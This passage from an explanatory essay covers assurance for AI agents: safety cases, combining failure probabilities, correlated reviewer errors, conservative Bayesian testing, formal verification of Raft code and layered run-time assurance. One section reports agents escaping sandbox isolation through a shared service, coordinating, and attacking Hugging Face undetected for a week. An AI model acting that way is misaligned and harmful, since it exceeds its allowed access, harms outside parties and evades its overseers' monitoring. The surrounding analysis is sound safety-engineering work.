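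Trials alone could never show this, because by the zero-failure bound RobotCorp would need 30,000 three-month periods without harm, or 7,500 years of operation. The case therefore relies on a chain of arguments. Each step has a warrant, a reason why the evidence supports the claim, and reviewers look for defeaters, facts that would undermine it.

One step in the argument is that people would take down harmful code in time. Barrett and colleagues raise three challenges to it: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the agent's capabilities within the three months, and code already in shipped products. The last is especially hard to answer, because switching off the agent does not stop a robot that is already running its code in a customer's factory. The team started from a safety case that Google DeepMind published, and eventually withdrew a warrant about oversight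 that it had taken from that case.

Barrett and colleagues don't argue that the agent is ready for use. They also found that AI developers don't currently supply safety cases for their models, so a customer like RobotCorp has no developer's safety case to build on for the model, the part of the system it understands least.

One proposal responds mainly to the worry that AI can now write a safety case that reads well but that nobody understands. Under this proposal, whoever approves a system should first show that they can explain the case, reason from it, predict with it, challenge it and revise it. Tests of these abilities have been designed but not yet tried on anyone.

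### When to add probabilities and when to multiply

The shop's $100 limit holds if the proof is right, every payment goes through the guard, and the payment records are accurate. Suppose the shop estimates that the chances of these conditions failing during a year are 0.1, 2 and 1 percent, respectively. The chance that at least one fails is then at most their sum, 3.1 percent, whether or not the failures are related.

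If the failures were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 3.08 percent, barely below the cautious figure of 3.1 percent. A perfect proof would reduce the total only to 3 percent, while more work on finding and closing other routes to the money could remove up to 2 percentage points.

Multiplying the error rates of two checks gives the rate at which both fail only if their errors are independent. Suppose a second model reviews every decision, each model is wrong on 2 percent of requests, and a wrong decision takes effect only if both are wrong. With independent errors, wrong decisions would take effect on 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent, of requests, which is 4 of the 10,000 daily requests.

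Now suppose that 1 percent of requests involve gift cards, and both models always get these wrong because they learned from similar data. Their other errors are independent, and each model is still wrong on 2 percent of all requests. Both models are then wrong on the same request about 1.01 percent of the time, or 101 requests a day, which is about 25 times as many as if all their errors were independent. From the two error rates alone, the shop can conclude only that both models are wrong together on at most 2 percent of requests.

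It can get the true figure by testing the reviewer on requests the agent got wrong. The reviewer would miss 50.5 percent of them, not 2 percent, so the true figure is 0.02 × 0.505, or 1.01 percent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes.

### How design evidence can replace some trials

Evidence from design and from testing can also support the same claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines the two using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Co-author Lorenzo Strigini had written with Littlewood about how little failure-free operation shows by itself.

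In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives each possible failure rate a probability before the test and updates these probabilities with the results. If the test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which nobody can justify in detail. In the conservative method, the assessor makes only a few statements that they can defend, then takes the least favorable answer from all the sets of starting probabilities consistent with those statements.

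Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND study of self-driving cars, in which a maker needed 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars were as safe as human drivers. Suppose the maker aimed for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and is 90 percent confident before road testing that it succeeded. That confidence might come from a simple safety system that can stop the car. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods because it need not use machine learning.

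Let p be the human death rate per mile, g the maker's goal of p / 100, and θ the confidence of 0.9. In the least favorable case, the cars either exactly meet the goal, with probability θ, or are just slightly worse than p. A rate that is only slightly too high is the hardest to expose by driving. After n miles without a death, the probability that the rate is no higher than p is therefore at least

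θ(1 − g)^n / (θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives, to a close approximation,

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − g)

With θ = 0.9 the logarithm is 0.747. Since p is 1.09 × 10^−8 and g is a hundredth of that, n is about 69 million miles. The fleet of 100 cars that needed 12.5 years for RAND's figure could drive this in just over three. (The two figures use different definitions of 95 percent confidence, so the comparison is only rough.)

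The method can also require more miles than RAND did. A maker that is only 10 percent confident in its design needs 476 million miles. If a maker's cars cause 43 deaths during the test, it needs 79 billion miles to show that they are 20 percent safer than human drivers, even if it started with 90 percent confidence. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion.

Suppose the shop wants to show a failure rate of at most 0.1 percent and is already 90 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.01 percent. The formula then gives about 830 trials instead of 3,000. But the shop has little basis for being that confident in a language model's judgment of torn jackets, because nobody can inspect the model's design. With 10 percent confidence, it would need about 5,700 trials. The method therefore requires fewer trials for systems in which a simple, verified part prevents the harm.

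Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much of the evidence still counts after an update. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles. If the maker is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no more testing. If the maker is 99 percent sure, the new version must drive another 19 million miles. If the maker is 80 percent sure, it must drive about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed.

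This happens even though the maker now has more evidence than when it started, because the old version's miles can't settle the 20 percent doubt about whether the new one is worse. The calculation also includes no design argument for the new version, only the belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. The maker would do better to check the new design and make that argument again.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as successful trials accumulate, if the runs may be correlated and the evidence about the design is weak. A very long record without a failure could also come from a system slightly less reliable than required that was tested repeatedly in much the same way.

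A company can also gather evidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes schemes that limit exposure at first and use each period of safe operation to justify increasing it. The shop could start with 100 requests a day and a $500 cap, and raise both as employees check the results.

### Testing what a proof assumes

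Proofs also need tests to check whether their assumptions are true. Raft, the method the etcd database uses to keep its computers in agreement, has a machine-checked proof. Yet Lim reports in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that the testing company Antithesis found bugs in every Raft program it tested.

The most serious bug in one of them, from the company HashiCorp, violated the proof's assumption that each computer finishes one operation before it starts another. To save time, HashiCorp's program handled "heartbeats", the leader's regular signals, separately from everything else. If a heartbeat from a new leader arrived while the old leader was preparing to store an entry, the old leader labeled its entry as though it belonged to the new leader's period. Different computers could then store different data in the same position. Two simultaneous refund requests cause the same kind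 of fault when both read a total of zero.

Gaps between a formal model and the code are common. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) attributes many of them to optimizations in which programmers take a step that is indivisible in the model and split it into several that run at once.

In November, Antithesis tried to close the gap for HashiCorp's program and for another from the etcd project. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 derived a formal model of each program from its code, while people chose which features to include and reviewed the safety properties. The team then repeated three activities:

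- They searched the model for states that violate a safety property.
- They tried to prove that no such state can occur.
- They ran the real program under simulated network faults and compared its behavior with the model.

Trace validation compares the program's runs with the model. The program records each change in its state, and a checker looks for a path through the model that produces the same record. If no such path exists, either the program or the model is wrong. The team fixed bugs in the code and gaps in the model until it could prove the properties and every test run matched the model.

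As in the Python projects, the team checked whether the program matched the model only on the runs it tested. Decentralized Thoughts' *Reasoning about Distributed Protocols with Smart Casual Verification* (2025) acknowledges that this is weaker than verifying the program itself. It is still much more targeted than ordinary testing, because every run checks the match between program and model, which is the one thing the proof does not cover.

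Companies can continue the comparison after release. *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) describes a tool at the monitoring company Datadog that checks live systems against their specifications. The tool revealed a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed. The shop could similarly compare its bank's list of payments with the guard's log every night. A payment that appears only in the bank's list did not go through the guard.

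### When isolation fails

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, in separate sandboxes intended to isolate them fully from one another. But the agents shared an internal service that was not designed to keep its users apart, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the service to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

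This can happen even if every sandbox is well built, because "these agents can't communicate" is a claim about the whole installation, including everything the sandboxes share. A tester could check that claim by having two agents try to pass a message through each shared service.

Tests of single agents would also have understated the danger, because METR found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached individually. Monitoring didn't limit the damage in time either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later.

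### How much assurance is enough

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of protection can make an agent safe, however good it is. In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to check on the people in Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Software can check the robot's plan against the rules before the robot sets off. The software needs current sensor data to detect that Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure, and it can react to someone stepping into the corridor only while the robot is moving.

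Because this information becomes available at different times, the paper concludes that an agent needs three separately certified layers. Each layer has a contract stating how likely its guarantee is to hold if its assumptions are met. The paper combines the layers by multiplying the probability that the first layer works by the probability that the second works given that the first did, and so on. Testing the reviewer on the agent's own mistakes follows the same approach.

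The argument is persuasive for robots but less so for the shop, because its agent has no moving parts for the third layer to control. Bensalem and colleagues concede that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well, because each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones and several layers may share one model. They call their formulas a target for certification rather than usable certificates. They also acknowledge that layers that blocked every action would satisfy the contracts.

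For low-stakes uses, others would settle for evaluation with monitoring. A modest failure rate takes relatively little testing to confirm, which supports their view. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a farm or factory vehicle with a target of one failure in 1,000 miles might need under 1,000 miles of testing, if its makers have good design evidence. The shop can also correct most of its mistakes by apologizing and paying what it owes. But this reasoning is safe only if something besides the evaluation limits the worst case. Without the cap, one message that spread online could cost the shop far more than anyone would expect from the measured failure rate.

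When a mistake can kill someone, there is a strong case for delaying deployment until stronger proof is available. The required failure rates are too low to confirm by testing, as Butler and Finelli showed for aircraft, and no cap can make up for a death. But a proof about a large model could take decades, and it may be enough to prove properties of the component that prevents the harm.

Aviation already uses this approach, called run-time assurance. The standard ASTM F3269 covers aircraft functions that are too complex to certify in the usual way. Designers add a simpler monitor and a backup, and the monitor switches control to the backup before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. Designers then mainly have to prove that the monitor and backup work. This is possible for an aircraft approaching a mountain because a simple program can detect the danger and pull up in time. There is no equivalent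 recovery once a medical agent has given a patient the wrong advice.

The European Union's AI Act relies on evaluation and monitoring more than on proof. Its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which are being phased in, require companies to manage risks throughout a system's life, test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, arrange human oversight, and monitor it after release. A substantial modification can require a new assessment. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the main duty under the Act would be to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. Even for high-risk systems, the Act sets no general maximum failure rate, so each company has to choose and defend its own threshold.
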